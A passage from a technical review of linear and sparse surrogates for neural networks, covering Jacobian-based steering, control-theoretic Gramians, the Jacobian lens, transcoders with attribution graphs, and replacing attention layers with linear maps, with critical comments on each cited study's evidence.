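In March 2026, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, used a reduced model of this kind to predict where in GPT-2 an added vector has the most effect. They tested ten datasets, covering sentiment, toxicity, irony, hate speech and question answering among other tasks. The procedure has five steps:

1. At each depth, average the last token's state over prompts of each class (such as toxic and harmless). The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the concept direction vₗ.
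2. On a second set of prompts, let only the last token's state vary and compute how each block's Jacobian acts on chosen directions. The researchers do this by automatic differentiation or by finite differences, which means nudging the state both ways and dividing the change in the block's output by the size of the nudge.
3. Project onto 32 directions. One is vₗ itself. The other 31 come from following the concept directions forward through Jacobians averaged over 128 prompts.
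4. Multiply the reduced matrices to predict each layer's gain, the change in the final state along the last concept direction per unit of vₖ added before block k. Average the gains over prompts.
5. Measure the true gains on a third set of prompts by adding and subtracting 0.1vₖ in the full model.

In GPT-2, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a change to the last token can't affect the others. Holding the others fixed therefore doesn't reduce accuracy.

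The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured gains across layers, averaged over datasets and three random seeds. Spearman correlation compares only the ranking of the layers, while Pearson correlation compares the gains themselves, ignoring differences in offset and scale.

| Model | Blocks | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
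| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

In GPT-2 Large, the gains rose steadily towards the last layers for some datasets and formed a broad plateau for others, and the predictions followed both shapes. Choosing the other 31 directions at random gave worse predictions.

The study shows that 32 dimensions are enough to predict the final concept score. This isn't evidence that the network responds linearly, because a full Jacobian necessarily predicts the effect of a small enough change correctly. The study doesn't test whether the reduced model reproduces the rest of the state.

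Even this result is weaker than it looks. For one prompt and one score, a single direction per layer is always enough to predict the gain from a small change. That direction is the gradient of the score with respect to the state, and its dot product with vₖ is the exact gain. One backward pass computes the gradient at every layer. The study adds evidence that 32 directions chosen in advance can serve many prompts. However, it compares averages over prompts, so errors on individual prompts can cancel. A useful baseline would treat every block as the identity, as if only the residual connection existed, and predict the gain as vₖ·v_L, where v_L is the final concept direction. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the Jacobians.

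Nettasinghe and Joseph present the rising correlations as a scaling principle, according to which larger models are easier to describe with a small linear model. Three models from the GPT-2 family are weak evidence for this principle. Nearly all of the improvement occurs between Medium and Large, some individual datasets don't follow the trend, and the comparison omits GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family.

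The trend seems more likely to come from differences in how much the Jacobians vary between prompts than from the number of dimensions. The Jacobians of GPT-2 Small may vary the most, which would fit the researchers' guess that greater width makes Jacobians more stable. If the number of dimensions were the limit, GPT-2 Small should have been the easiest to model. A linear model of one prompt has to follow at most 12 injected changes at any depth, one per block, so 32 directions are more than enough, whereas GPT-2 Large has up to 36 changes. Comparing Jacobians across prompts in all three models would test whether their variation explains the trend.

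The predicted gains can also be used to spread an intervention over several layers. If uₖ is the amount of vₖ added before block k, the predicted effect is Σ gₖuₖ, where gₖ is the gain. The schedule that reaches a target effect with the least energy, Σ uₖ², makes each uₖ proportional to gₖ. In GPT-2 Large, this schedule needed the least energy, or tied for the least, on every dataset and target. Adding equal amounts at every layer usually took two to five times as much energy, and intervening only at the last layer often took about ten times as much.

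Much of this advantage follows from the definition of energy. Because energy depends on the square of each injection's size, spreading a change over 36 equally sensitive layers needs 1/36 of the energy of making it at one. The comparison with equal injections across the layers is fairer, but anyone who measured the 36 gains directly could compute the same schedule without a surrogate. The target shifts were small, from 0.05 to 0.2 in the concept score, and the researchers didn't test whether the generated text changed.

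Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about interventions that do change behaviour. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, they trained vectors that, when added to a hidden state, make a model perform a task without examples. They report that later layers act on these vectors largely linearly. Vectors added at early layers mostly rotate towards words relevant to the task, while those added at late layers mostly change in length.

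### Steering every prompt with the same Jacobians

Computing new Jacobians for every prompt is too slow for steering a model while it generates text. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compute one set in advance and use it for all prompts. They linearise each block around the average last-token state of example prompts with the desired property, such as harmlessness.

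They then apply the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory. For a linear system, it finds the corrections that minimize a weighted sum of the squared distance from a target and the squared size of the corrections. It works backwards from the last layer, so each correction allows for what later layers will do to it. The result is one matrix Kₗ per layer. During generation, the controller measures the state's component along a concept direction vₗ, compares it with a target βₗ, and adds

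(βₗ − vₗ·hₗ)Kₗvₗ

This can work only if a layer's Jacobian is similar from one prompt to the next. Skifstad and colleagues tested this by comparing 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. Their score compares the leading left singular vectors of two matrices, weighted by singular values, and equals 1 when the vectors match. The score was about 0.8 in early and late layers for unrelated prompts, and lower in between. Prompts that were all about clouds gave more consistent scores, but these were still only about 0.5 in the middle layers. The linear approximation is therefore weakest in the middle of the network.

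Even a score of 1 wouldn't guarantee similar Jacobians, because the score compares only left singular vectors, which are output directions, and leaves out the input directions. Suppose one matrix copies the first entry of its input to the first entry of its output, and another copies the second entry there. Their score is 1, although one output depends only on the first input entry and the other only on the second. A more direct test would be to apply one prompt's Jacobian to another prompt's deviations and measure the error.

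The researchers also derived a bound on how far the steered state can stray from the reference states:

‖δₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖·‖δ₁‖ + Σᵢ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖·(‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖²)

Here δ₁ is the initial deviation, and Φₖ,ᵢ is the product of the controlled layers' matrices, Jₗ − Kₗ, from layer i up to layer k. The bracket contains the two errors that layer i adds. The term with Lᵢ comes from the block's curvature and quadruples when the deviation doubles. The term εᵢ arises because the reference is an average over prompts, and a nonlinear block doesn't map an average state exactly to the average of the next states. Earlier errors fade if the controlled layers shrink deviations, and build up otherwise.

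In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the measured deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. This isn't a demanding test, because each Lᵢ was set to the largest value observed in similar runs. On prompts unlike the reference, such as Japanese text steered towards the states of a prompt about code, the linearisation error grew and the bound became looser, but the measured deviation remained stable. Feedback probably helps, because the controller measures the real state at each layer and corrects it. A small deviation therefore doesn't mean that the linear model could have predicted the state by itself.

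To test what the Jacobians contribute, the researchers built a second controller with the same kind of target but no model of the layers. They tuned each controller separately, and the table gives the share of toxic continuations for each.

| Model | Unsteered | Without Jacobians | With Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
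| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% |

The Jacobians seem to help, though hardly at all in the largest of these models, and steering raised perplexity on Gemma-2-2B from 8.95 to 12.26. At the same moderate target, the controller without Jacobians removed more toxicity. On highly toxic prompts, it cut Gemma-2-2B's toxicity rate from 33% to 4.5%, compared with 12.4% for the controller with Jacobians. At stronger targets, text from the controller without Jacobians usually became incoherent, while text from the other mostly did not. The Jacobians therefore help most when the deviations are large, which is where a linear approximation should be least accurate. Even when their predictions are poor, they may be a rough guide to which corrections later layers will amplify.

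### Ranking directions with Gramians

Control theory also offers a general way to decide which directions a reduced model should keep. Let B be the Jacobian from a network's input to a hidden layer, and C the Jacobian from that layer to the output. The controllability Gramian, BBᵀ, describes how far small input changes move the state in each direction. The observability Gramian, CᵀC, describes how much the output changes when the state moves in each direction.

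In a layer with three neurons, each with its own input and output, the Gramians are diagonal, with one entry per neuron.

| Neuron | Response to input | Effect on output | Controllability | Observability | Square root of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 varies the most and neuron 2 has the largest effect per unit of change, but neuron 3 passes the strongest signal from input to output. The last column contains the Hankel singular values, which in general are the square roots of the eigenvalues of BBᵀCᵀC. Balanced truncation, a standard method for simplifying linear systems, keeps the directions with the largest Hankel singular values.

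In *From Black-Box to White-Box*, Moon (2025) applies these ideas to neurons in two toy networks, one with four hidden neurons and one with six. He linearises a network at one input, stacks all its hidden layers into a single state, and computes the eigenvectors of BBᵀCᵀC. To score a neuron's importance, he squares its entry in each eigenvector, multiplies by the corresponding Hankel singular value, and sums the results.

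The method's Hankel singular values are the singular values of CB, the network's ordinary Jacobian from input to output, so they add no information beyond the Jacobian. In Moon's first example, which has one input and one output, the only singular value, 0.288, is the slope of the output. The importance scores do add information about neurons, but with one input, the only relevant eigenvector is proportional to B. The scores therefore rank neurons only by how strongly they respond to the input, although the method was also meant to measure their effect on the output.

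Moon also gives first-layer neurons an observability of zero because they have no direct connection to the output, although they affect it through the second layer. Multiplying the layer Jacobians in his example shows that a one-unit increase in each of the two first-layer neurons changes the output by about 0.27 and −0.37, respectively. The second neuron has the larger effect per unit, but its importance score is about a tenth of the first's (0.020 against 0.191).

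*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, July 2026) avoids these problems by averaging over data and treating each layer separately. Its controllability Gramian W_c is the covariance of a layer's hidden states. Its observability Gramian W_o is the average of CᵀC over inputs, where C is the Jacobian of the class scores with respect to that layer. Hamadouche and Hussain compute the eigenvalues of W_c^½W_oW_c^½, which equal those of W_cW_o, and count how many are needed to reach 99.99% of their total.

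For an MNIST classifier with four SiLU layers of 256 neurons, the number of dimensions kept in each layer was 114, 90, 63 and 10. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with layers of 2,048, 1,024, 1,024 and 512 neurons, it was 410, 521, 398 and 10. The number for the last layer can't exceed 10, because the ten class scores depend linearly on that layer. Selecting directions by covariance alone would have kept 998 of 1,024 dimensions in the MNIST network and 4,319 of 4,608 in the CIFAR-10 network, so most of the reduction comes from discarding directions that hardly affect the output.

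Hamadouche and Hussain used the counts to project the original network's states onto the chosen directions and to set the layer widths of new networks, which they trained.

| Network | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.60% | 54.45% |
| Original with projected states | 96.00% | 53.71% |
| New network | 95.45% | 54.44% |
| Linear classifier | 90.70% | 38.71% |

The new networks have 73% and 83% fewer parameters than the originals, and the one for CIFAR-10 runs about three times as fast. But they aren't surrogates, because they aren't trained to reproduce the original states. Projection preserves a connection to those states and lowers accuracy only slightly, but it adds parameters, and the study doesn't report the error in the states.

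The study also doesn't show that choosing widths from the Gramians works well. That would require training other networks with the same number of parameters but different widths. On CIFAR-10, the smaller network had a lower cross-entropy than the original (1.52 against 1.74), which suggests that the original was overfitting. If so, many other small networks might have done as well as this one.

### The Jacobian lens

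Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026 to find concepts in a model's hidden states that the model could put into words. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains what the lens detects. The lens uses the Jacobian from a token's state at some layer to the final-layer state of a token τ positions later. It averages this matrix over many texts and a range of lags τ to get J̄. To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by J̄, normalises the result, and converts it to token scores with the model's unembedding matrix.

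J̄ is therefore a single linear map that stands in for all the remaining layers. If hidden states were Gaussian, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the least-squares surrogate by Stein's lemma. Yan and colleagues (2026) analyze the lens under this assumption. Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, so the two maps can differ, as in the earlier example of a ReLU with two clusters of inputs.

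An average Jacobian may not resemble any of the individual Jacobians. Suppose that in one text a network multiplies the first entry of the state by 1 and the second by 0.1, and in another text it does the reverse. Each Jacobian scales one entry much more than the other, but their average multiplies both by 0.55. Ostrow and colleagues found that, in four language models, the average Jacobian's singular values and vectors differed clearly from those of individual Jacobians.

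Averaging preserves a direction if a change along it has a similar effect everywhere. For a direction v of length 1, the length of J̄v is the product of three numbers:

- the magnitude, which is the average length of the response to v over all texts and lags
- the lag coherence, the fraction of that length that remains after averaging each text's responses over lags
- the context coherence, the fraction of the remainder that survives averaging over texts

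Suppose there are two texts and one lag, and the response to v in the first text is (1, 0). If the response in the second text is also (1, 0), the context coherence is 1. If it is (0, 1), the average response is (0.5, 0.5) and the coherence is 0.71. If it is (−1, 0), the responses cancel and the lens doesn't detect v, even though v has a strong effect in both texts.

None of the three numbers depends on how much the hidden states vary along v, so a direction that the lens selects can account for almost any share of their variance. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the concepts they identified never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. A low R² on hidden states is therefore not evidence that the lens has failed.

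The product formula follows from the definitions and holds for any network, so experiments can show which factors matter in practice but can't confirm the formula itself. Ostrow and colleagues fitted lenses for four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, then measured the top 50 directions on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. All three factors tended to fall from the first direction to the last, and the directions were more coherent than random ones in every model. Directions chosen by variance also had large magnitudes but showed much less order.

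For a sharper test, the researchers trained two-layer transformers on a toy task, predicting sequences generated by three hidden variables. Each variable moves around a ring of eight positions at 0, 2 or 4 positions per token. The fastest jumps to the opposite side of the ring at every token, so the effects of evidence about its position reverse from one token to the next and cancel when averaged. The theory predicts that the lens should rank the slowest variable first and the fastest last. The lens did so in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

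The theory was less accurate when a separate signal randomly reversed the meaning of the evidence. For an ideal predictor, the context coherence of the affected variable would be zero, but in the transformers it was much higher.

The lens will tend to miss information that changes from word to word, such as grammatical roles. Ostrow and colleagues propose a variant that multiplies the Jacobian at lag τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging, which favours effects that rotate at a chosen frequency ω. On the toy task, the variant picked out the variables whose speed matched ω. They have not yet applied it to a language model.

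## Sparse replacement layers with linear connections

A single linear map often approximates a feedforward layer poorly. A transcoder is more flexible because it keeps one simple nonlinearity. It is a wide layer of units called features, only a few of which are active on any token, and it is trained to reproduce the feedforward layer's output from the same input. The connections from one layer's features to the next are linear once attention and normalisation are frozen, so researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones.

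Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, used transcoders to trace computations in language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Sparse autoencoders also find features, but they only reconstruct the hidden state at one point in the network. Tracing one of their features through a feedforward layer means tracing it through many neurons, each of which applies an activation function. A transcoder replaces the whole layer, which removes those neurons from the calculation.

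### Transcoders and their variants

For a feedforward layer with input h and output y, a transcoder computes

- z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)
- ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's row of W_enc is its encoder vector, the direction in h that activates it. Its column of W_dec is its decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The transcoder's only nonlinearity is f, which is usually ReLU, JumpReLU (which keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero) or top-k (which keeps only the k largest values). While the same features stay active, the transcoder is exactly affine, like a ReLU network within one of its linear regions.

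Training minimizes the average of

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

over the calibration data. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate output. (Top-k transcoders don't need the penalty, because k already limits the number of active features.) The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used for Qwen 3 models have 163,840 features per layer, although the residual stream of the smallest model has only 1,024 entries.

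A skip transcoder adds a linear path from input to output:

ŷ = W_dec z + W_skip h + b_dec

The new term, W_skip h, is an ordinary linear surrogate, and the features only have to reproduce what it misses. Setting W_skip to zero gives the ordinary transcoder, so the best skip transcoder can't have a higher training loss than the best ordinary one. The disadvantage is that W_skip h is active on every token and doesn't divide into features that a person could interpret.

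A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature write to its own layer and to every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained these on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The output for layer l is a sum over all features up to that layer,

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σₖ≤ₗ W_dec⁽ᵏ→ˡ⁾ z⁽ᵏ⁾

and the loss, summed over layers, is

Σₗ ‖y⁽ˡ⁾ − ŷ⁽ˡ⁾‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c·‖dᵢ⁽ˡ⁾‖·zᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

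where dᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ joins all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer l, and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty on a strongly active feature hardly depends on how active it is.

Cross-layer features shorten the traced paths. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features that activated each other. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. On average, paths from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

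But the shorter path may not be the one the model takes. Suppose a model computes A in layer 1 and uses A to compute B in layer 2. A transcoder that follows these steps needs two active features. If a single layer-1 feature can detect the inputs that lead to B and write B's output directly into layer 2, the sparsity penalty favours this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies this incentive in a toy model and gives preliminary evidence that, in real language models, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can imply quite different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

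### The local replacement model

One can replace all of a model's feedforward layers with transcoders and run the result, but its outputs will differ from the original's. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues remove the difference by building a local replacement model. With per-layer transcoders, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, its normalisation denominators and the output of every feedforward layer.
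2. Exchange each feedforward layer for its transcoder. For each token, add the error term y − ŷ as a constant vector, so that the layer's output is exactly right.
3. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their recorded values, as in Golden's detached Jacobian.
4. Calculate the contribution of every token embedding, active feature and error term to the input of each later feature, and to the model's scores for the next token.

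The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = zₛ · eₜᵀJdₛ

where zₛ is the activation of s, dₛ is its decoder vector and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. J is the Jacobian between the two places in the residual stream, calculated with everything frozen and all feedforward outputs held constant. It therefore covers only the routes through residual connections and frozen attention. Any effect that passes through a third feature appears as two separate contributions. For a cross-layer feature, one adds up this expression over all the layers it writes to before t.

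For example, suppose a token's residual stream is (1, 1) when it reaches a feedforward layer whose true output is (2, 1). The transcoder has one active feature, with activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0.3), so it outputs (2, 0.6) and leaves an error of (0, 0.4). A feature in the next layer has the encoder vector (0.5, 1). If we ignore attention, normalisation and biases, this feature's input is the sum of three contributions.

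| Source | Vector in the residual stream | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (1, 1) | 1.5 |
| First feature | (2, 0.6) | 1.6 |
| Error term | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 3.5 |

Removing the first feature lowers the second feature's input from 3.5 to 1.9. If the second feature uses JumpReLU with a threshold of 2, its activation falls from 3.5 to 0, not to 1.9. The contributions are linear only before each feature's activation function, the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model.

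Even a short prompt can produce millions of contributions, so researchers keep only those that most affect the output and draw them as an attribution graph. They use the graph to choose interventions on the original model. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen 3 14B the text "Someone who handles financial records is", and the model continued it with "an". In the graph, features for "accountant" contributed to features that promote "an", which suggests that the model represented the noun before it produced the article. Setting such features to zero lowered the probability of "an" on similar prompts. Multiplying them by five raised it in cases where a model had wrongly predicted "a", while multiplying random features by five did not.

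### What the exact contributions leave out

The contributions in an attribution graph are exact for any transcoder, even a bad one. A transcoder that always outputs zero still gives a local replacement model that matches the original, because the error terms then contain the full output of every feedforward layer. The match is therefore not evidence that the features explain anything. The features explain less when more of the output depends on error terms.

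Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error terms. An error term affects later features but has no traceable inputs, so tracing stops there. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused another prompt, written in scrambled capital letters, that asked for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

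As with the detached Jacobian, freezing attention hides why the model attended to particular tokens. A transformer can continue the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word that followed. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku directly connected "Sally" in the prompt to "Sally" in the output, but did not show why attention had selected that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, the graph connected the answer, B, to features on the tokens after "(B)" without showing how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

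The local replacement model may also respond wrongly to a change, even though it matches the original model beforehand. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models, the responses one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and they diverged much further in later layers. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct layer outputs better, did worse on this test, especially in predicting the size of a response. They suspect the frozen normalisation is the cause, since the original model's normalisation would rescale a state that had grown too large.

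The graphs predict the relative sizes of effects better than their absolute sizes. When researchers removed one feature at a time from the original model, the effects on other features had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influences calculated from the graphs. A graph is therefore a reasonable guide to which features to test first, but not to how much the output will change.

### Fidelity with and without error terms

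Testing how much of a model's computation the transcoders capture requires leaving out the error terms and letting attention and normalisation run normally. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features. It left about 11.5% of the layer outputs unexplained, with an average of 88 active features per token. The replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original model's on 50% of prompts.

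This figure is lower than it would be on ordinary text because Ameisen and colleagues, to avoid trivial predictions, kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. For example, if they had added an equal number of easy prompts and the replacement had matched the original on 90% of them, the same transcoder would have scored 70%.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a top-1 agreement of 98.7% for Qwen 3 0.6B with per-layer transcoders. The researchers used 50 prompts for each of three operations on a chatbot's stored memories, so 98.7% corresponds to 148 of 150 prompts. Each prompt ended in a fixed piece of JSON code, and they compared only the next token. For one operation, the expected answer was one of four words, such as "UPDATE" or "DELETE". Model size doesn't explain the high score, because the 4B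 and 8B models scored 97.3% and the 14B model scored 98.7%.

Mao and colleagues don't specify whether this test included error terms, which would have guaranteed near-perfect agreement. The average KL divergence for the 0.6B model was only 0.0004, which would be remarkably low if the errors in all 28 feedforward layers were left uncorrected. The researchers found no features with a detectable effect on two of the three operations in this model, and they cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason, but it can't rule that out if the errors were added back.

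*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) measured fidelity with and without error terms in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns noise into an image in four steps. The study trained 32 transcoders, one for the image stream and one for the text stream in each of 16 blocks. With all 32 in place at every step and no error terms, the final image representations had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 to the original model's over 512 prompts. The pictures kept the composition and style but differed in textures and small objects. The local replacement model, which has error terms and frozen attention and normalisation, scored between 0.985 and 1.000.

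Those two results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used the local replacement model at only one of the four steps at a time. The score was lowest when they used it at the first step, since later steps amplified its rounding errors. The cosine similarity of 0.784 is also hard to judge by itself. For two vectors of the same length, it means that the squared difference between them is 43% of their squared length. The model also has another 41 blocks, which the researchers left unchanged. Running the model with the 32 feedforward layers removed would have shown how low the score can go.

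In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts a cell's type from a list of its most active genes. Replacing all its feedforward layers with transcoders raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the layers, the baseline, raised it to 12.67. The transcoders' recovery score is therefore 0.79, on a scale where 0 matches the baseline and 1 matches the original model. But the increase in loss from 2.48 to 4.63 multiplies perplexity by more than eight.

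| Model | Error terms | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer language model | No | Top-1 agreement, uncertain predictions | 50% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Not specified | Top-1 agreement, token after a JSON prefix | 98.7% |
| FLUX.1[schnell], all four steps | No | Cosine similarity of final images | 0.784 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], one step | Yes | Cosine similarity of final images | 0.985–1.000 |
| Single-cell model | No | KL divergence from the original | 2.41 |

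These results can't be ranked because top-1 agreement is a coarser measure than KL divergence, neither applies to images, and the studies replaced different shares of their models. A fair comparison would run each set of transcoders in the same model on ordinary text, without error terms, and compare the results with those from the same model with its feedforward layers removed.

Fidelity also affects how much of an attribution graph one can interpret. In FLUX, features accounted for 84% of the input to the traced features in the text stream but only 46% in the image stream, where error terms made up 30%. (These include contributions that the researchers cut off to limit the size of the graph.) The transcoders also fitted the text stream better, leaving at most about 1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 4% to 30% in the image stream.

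### Comparison with the original neurons

Only some of a feedforward layer's neurons are strongly active on any token, so the layer already has sparse units of a kind. Arora and colleagues had traced computations through these neurons directly. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested whether transcoders are any better than the neurons. Their main example was Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons in each feedforward layer. For each token, they kept only the 32, 64 or 128 most active neurons per layer and set the others to zero. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features.

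Without further training, the pruned neurons gave a high KL divergence and a fraction of variance unexplained above 1, so a constant would have predicted the layer outputs better. Shabalin and Piotrowski think the extra normalisation after each feedforward layer in Gemma 3 is partly responsible. They then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the pruned output, which brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders but still left substantially more variance unexplained than the transcoders did. KL divergence was also lower than the transcoders' in the other models tested, from the Gemma, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families.

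Adding a linear path from the layer's input, as in a skip transcoder, improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence. Across models, this version explained more variance than the transcoders did. Whether the transcoders reconstruct better therefore depends on which correction the neurons get.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the neurons already contain what matters for the model's predictions, and that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting behaviour. However, they trained the corrections partly to minimize KL divergence, whereas the transcoder losses described above reward only reconstruction and sparsity. The corrections could therefore learn to favour the directions that later layers depend on. The obvious control is to train the same linear map on the transcoders' outputs. This would leave the features unchanged, because one can merge the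 map into the decoder vectors. Without this control, the lower KL divergence shows that a few dozen neurons per layer can be enough, but not that transcoder features are worse.

Their other evidence comes from 13 published transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They looked for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one neuron. In the Gemma 3 transcoders two-thirds of the way through the model, these made up 6% to 37% of all features but 58% to 83% of all activations. Many of the features that researchers see in attribution graphs may therefore be copies of neurons.

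The remaining features seem less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each transcoder had about 260,000 features, but only about 8% of the features in one had a close match in the other, and most of those also matched a neuron. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real layer's. The features that match neurons reached this similarity on their own, while the rest reached only about 0.05. A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs fairly well and still respond quite differently from the layer to small changes in the input.

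The case for transcoders is partly about how easy they are to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders outperformed pruned neurons on reconstruction, output agreement and automated tests of interpretability. This is consistent with the newer result, because they pruned the neurons without training a correction, and Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that uncorrected neurons do worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found some advantages for transcoders. In a search for features that detect particular two-word phrases, such as "social security", the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but harder over their full range. Some of the Gemma transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons at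 the same number of active units.

Most of these results concern per-layer transcoders. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers tended to be less similar to any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a tentative sign that cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation. But a feature that combines the work of several layers needn't resemble any single neuron, so one would expect a correlation like this even if the connections were accurate. Changing such features and comparing the response with the original model's would be a more direct test.

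## Replacing attention layers and blocks with linear maps to shrink a model

Transcoders are usually larger than the layers they replace. Researchers who want a smaller or faster model use plain linear maps instead, and they replace attention layers and whole blocks as well as feedforward layers. Most methods have the same five steps:

1. Run calibration data through the model and record the states that enter and leave each layer.
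2. Choose the layers to replace, usually ones that change the residual stream very little or that a linear map fits well.
3. Fit a map from the input states to the output states, usually by least squares.
4. Install the map in place of the layers, or multiply it into neighbouring weights.
5. Measure the new model's speed and its performance on benchmark tasks.

A simpler way to shrink a model is to delete the layers and let the residual connections carry the state past them. As with single feedforward layers, the fairest test of a linear map is whether it does better than deleting the layers it replaces.

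### Neural Block Linearization

*Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) replaces attention layers with linear maps in language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each attention layer, the method (NBL) records the inputs X and outputs Y on 256 samples of web text and computes the least-squares surrogate WX + b. It uses the same regression formula as Belrose and Rigg, but estimates the averages from the recorded states instead of calculating them from the weights. The residual connection stays in place, so the map replaces only what attention adds to the residual stream.

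The map acts on each token separately, so it moves no information between tokens. In the "Aunt Sally" text, a surrogate would receive only the state of the second "Aunt", so it couldn't supply "Sally" unless an earlier layer had already brought the name there. NBL can therefore work only where other attention layers move the information the model needs. Mistral-7B has 32 attention layers, and the 16 that NBL replaces first are the upper 16, perhaps because the lower 16 have already done most of the copying.

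Erdogan and colleagues choose layers with canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the input direction and the output direction whose values are most strongly correlated, then the most correlated pair among directions uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the singular values of C_YY^(−½)·C_YX·C_XX^(−½), where C_YX is the covariance matrix between outputs and inputs, and C_YY and C_XX are the covariance matrices of the outputs and of the inputs. For a layer with as many outputs as inputs, the researchers prove that

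normalised error ≤ Σ (1 − ρᵢ²)

The normalised error is the surrogate's fraction of variance unexplained. NBL replaces the layers with the lowest bounds.

The bound can't guarantee that a map is accurate. If all 4,096 correlations for a state in Mistral-7B were 0.99, each term would be 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 and the bound would be about 81.5, while the true error would be only 0.0199. Always returning the average output would give an error of 1, so a bound above 1 doesn't show that a map does any better than that. The exact error is Σ wᵢ(1 − ρᵢ²), where wᵢ is the share of the output's variance along the i-th output direction. The bound is much larger because the proof replaces each share with 1, although the shares add up to 1.

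The bound can still be used to rank layers, but the ranking may be poor. Suppose a layer's output has two directions, one with 99% of the variance and one with 1%. If a linear map predicts one direction perfectly and the other not at all, the error is 0.01 when it predicts the first and 0.99 when it predicts the second, but the bound is 1 in both cases. The exact error seems a better criterion, since it requires only the covariance matrices that NBL already computes.

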